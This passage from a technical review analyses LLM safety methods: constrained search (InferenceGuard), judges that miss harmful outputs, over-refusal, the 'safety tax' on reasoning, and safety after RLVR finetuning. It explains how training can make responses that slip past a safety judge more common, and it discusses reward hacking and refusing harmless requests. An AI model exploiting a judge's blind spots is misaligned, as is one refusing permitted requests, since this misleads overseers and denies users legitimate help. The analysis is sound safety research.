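where c is the cost of the latest step and γ is the discount factor. The method replaces the ordinary task score with an infinite penalty whenever the budget reaches zero.

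The practical version generates a response in blocks of 32 tokens. It samples many possible continuations, usually 128, gives a large penalty to any that exhaust the budget, and keeps the best quarter. If the budget is 10 and the first block uses 4, a continuation that uses 5 would avoid the penalty and one that uses 7 would not (ignoring the discount). If no continuation is safe, the search samples again, avoiding tokens it has already tried in the same positions. An optional critic, a network with about 0.7 billion parameters, predicts from the language model's internal state whether the finished response will stay within budget.

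The almost-sure theorem states that an optimal policy for the problem with the infinite penalty stays within budget with probability 1 if its expected cost is finite. This holds because any positive probability of a response over budget would make the expected cost infinite.

The theorem depends on several conditions:

- Some policy must be able to stay within budget.
- Costs must be non-negative. Some of the average costs in the experiments are negative. If the budget uses the same scores, a very harmless opening could pay for a harmful ending.
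- The search must find the optimal policy. The real search samples a limited number of continuations and uses a large finite penalty.

Even when the theorem applies, it guarantees only that the total cost stays within the budget, which was 10 in the experiments. A response can therefore have some cost and still count as safe.

| | Alpaca-7B: safe / reward / seconds | Beaver-7B-v3: safe / reward / seconds |
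|---|---|---|
| Original model | 29.47% / 6.15 / 1.1 | 75.89% / 5.83 / 1.2 |
| InferenceGuard without critic | 88.14% / 7.08 / 65 | 99.7% / 10.26 / 39 |
| InferenceGuard with critic | 91.04% / 6.81 / 71 | 100% / 10.27 / 39 |

The search improved both safety and reward, but it took 30 to 65 times as long per response. It worked much better on Beaver, which Safe RLHF had already made safer. One comparison method, which chose each token by its safety cost, was 98.4% safe on Beaver but had a reward of almost zero. Ji and colleagues note that methods of this type mostly produced very short answers, much as a robot can stay safe by hardly moving.

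The failure rates compatible with the 100% result depend on the number of test prompts. According to the paper, the dataset has 3,400 test samples. If each one produced a response, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.09%, at 95% confidence. But nearly all the reported percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 759, such as 91.04%, which is 691 out of 759. If the test used only 759 prompts, the upper bound is 0.39%.

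The search also used the same cost model that graded the results, so a score of 100% means that the search always found a response the cost model accepted. If the Alpaca set had 759 prompts, the search found no such response for 68 of them. Returning a fixed refusal for those prompts would probably have raised the measured rate on Alpaca to 100% too, as long as the cost model accepted the refusal. The study did not cover jailbreaks.

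### When the judge misses harmful responses

If the judge misses some harmful responses, a model can have a measured safety rate of 1.0 and still produce them. Suppose 10% of a model's responses are harmful and the judge detects 90% of those. Out of 10,000 responses, 900 are harmful and detected, 100 are harmful and missed, and 9,000 are harmless. If training removes all the responses that the judge detects as harmful and leaves the others in proportion, 100 of the remaining 9,100 are harmful. The measured safety rate is 1.0, but the true rate is about 0.989. Testing more responses with the same judge wouldn't reveal the difference.

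Training can also make the missed responses more common. A detailed answer to a dangerous question may score higher for helpfulness than a refusal, and nothing offsets that advantage if the judge misses the answer. With the KL penalty from earlier, the best policy multiplies a response's original probability by exp(r/β), where r is its reward. The table continues the example with β = 0.1.

| Extra reward for the missed responses | Measured safety rate | True share of harmful responses |
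|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 2.9% |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 62% |

Real judges make errors on this scale. Dai and colleagues report that their cost models classified between 84.5% and 95.6% of test responses correctly, but they don't report missed harms and false alarms separately. The RePO results also differ widely by judge, at 96.1% and 72.0% for the same Alpaca model. The judges mostly saw different prompts, and their results already differed by 20 percentage points before training, so the gap doesn't prove that training exploited the cost model.

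Developers can estimate the miss rate by asking people to label a sample of the responses that the judge accepted. If a sample of 2,995 contains no harmful responses, developers can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of accepted responses are harmful. They have to repeat this after each round of finetuning, because the new model may have learned to produce responses that the judge misses. People's labels are also imperfect. In the Safe RLHF project, crowdworkers agreed with one another on safety only 66.5% of the time.

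Sun and colleagues argue that a single overall safety score invites reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without becoming safer. They split the score into four parts: whether the reasoning assesses the request's safety, whether the whole output is free of malicious content, whether the reasoning and answer agree, and whether the answer is useful. A language model grades each part. For three of them, it uses guidelines that a different model wrote for that prompt. This should make some errors less likely, but both models can miss the same harm.

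### Refusing harmless requests

A model that refuses everything has a safety rate of 1.0 if refusals count as safe. The constraint makes some refusals necessary, because every useful answer to certain requests would be harmful. Refusing a harmless request means the policy hasn't learned enough, because a better policy could answer it safely.

When the cost limit is zero, false alarms can force such refusals if the judge flags every useful answer to a question. If it wrongly flags every useful answer about medicine doses, for example, the model has to refuse all questions about them. If it wrongly flags only 5% of the good answers to each question, the model can still choose from the other 95%. A stricter judge, such as one that accepts only scores below −2, would catch more harmful responses but make forced refusals more likely, because it would also reject more harmless responses.

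Safety tests with only harmful requests can't detect this problem. A language model's equivalent of the safe success rate has to include ordinary requests and count an unnecessary refusal as a failure to complete the task.

### The safety tax on reasoning

Safety training can also make a model worse at tasks unrelated to safety. Huang and colleagues call this loss the "safety tax". They finetuned the reasoning model s1.1-32B on 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses. The DirectRefusal dataset paired each question with a short, fixed line of reasoning and a refusal, while the SafeChain dataset had long reasoning before the answer. They measured accuracy on mathematics and science questions, and the share of harmful answers to 1,000 new prompts.

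| Model | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training (s1.1-32B) | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal reduced harmful answers to eight out of 1,000, but the model became worse at reasoning than it had been before its reasoning training. On another model, LIMO32B, SafeChain lowered accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 49.5% to 41.4% without making the model safer.

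These experiments used supervised training on refusals and included no reasoning tasks to preserve the model's other skills, so they don't show that making a model safer always weakens those skills this much. The loss also depended on the training data. Training on SafeChain lowered a DeepSeek model's score on the science questions by only one point, possibly because another DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain data. But it also reduced the model's share of harmful answers only from 50.7% to 42.1%.

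Short reasoning may not be the main cause of the loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a study in which safety training with shorter reasoning gave a better trade-off. The paper also describes a method that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that earlier methods reduced the loss but still left a slight one.

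### Finetuning on tasks with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics or code. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues argue that this finetuning can improve a model without making it less safe.

The proof uses the same KL formula. The best policy multiplies the original probability of each line of reasoning by exp(g/β), where g is the chance that the line leads to a correct answer. If g is statistically independent of safety, this factor is the same on average for safe and unsafe lines, so the safety rate stays at the base model's value, whether that is 1.0 or 0.9.

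Independence is plausible for a harmful prompt if no answer to it earns a reward. But the proof treats each prompt separately, and a neural network uses the same weights for all of them. Training on mathematics can therefore change how the model responds to a dangerous request that never appeared in training.

In the experiments, the harmful response rate fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points after finetuning with verifiable rewards, and rose by an average of 24.8 points after supervised finetuning on reasoning examples. The changes differed between models. The table combines results from five test sets, with 1,418 harmful prompts in total.

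| Starting model | Finetuning | Harmful before | Harmful after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Verifiable rewards, REINFORCE++ algorithm | 59.8% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Verifiable rewards, GRPO algorithm | 59.8% | 51.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Verifiable rewards, mathematics | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Verifiable rewards, mathematics | 14.5% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Verifiable rewards, code | 14.5% | 15.2% |
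| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Verifiable rewards, mathematics | 9.8% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised, OpenThinker | 9.8% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised, s1.1 | 9.8% | 44.1% |

The average improvement came entirely from the two models based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which gave harmful answers to most harmful prompts before this training. The other four models trained with verifiable rewards became slightly less safe. These include all three that started from an instruction-tuned assistant, the closest equivalent to a base policy that is already fairly safe. The results support the claim that training with verifiable rewards reduces safety much less than supervised finetuning does, but not the claim that it keeps a high safety rate unchanged.

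Task performance improved substantially, with Qwen2.5-7B's score on a set of competition mathematics problems rising from 64.6% to 78.2%. Cho and colleagues also used a second judge, and the two judges' results sometimes differed. On the largest test set, training on code lowered one judge's average harm score from 1.45 to 1.20 on a scale of 0 to 4, but slightly raised the share of responses that the other judge rated harmful, from 14.3% to 14.9%.

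Sun and colleagues train on safety and reasoning tasks together. Each batch produces a safety gradient g_s and a reasoning gradient g_r, which are the directions of change that each goal calls for. If the two conflict, the method removes the conflicting part of the safety gradient:

g̃_s = g_s − (min{0, g_s · g_r} / ‖g_r‖²) g_r.

For example, if g_r = (1, 0) and g_s = (−0.6, 0.8), the corrected safety gradient is (0, 0.8). For small enough steps, the safety update doesn't reduce reasoning performance. The researchers report that models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters became safer and made fewer unnecessary refusals, without losing general reasoning ability.

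This rule puts reasoning ahead of safety. If the only way to make a response safer is to give up some reasoning performance, the correction cancels the safety update and the response stays unsafe. A developer who requires a safety rate of 1.0 would need the opposite rule, which removes from the reasoning update whatever conflicts with safety.
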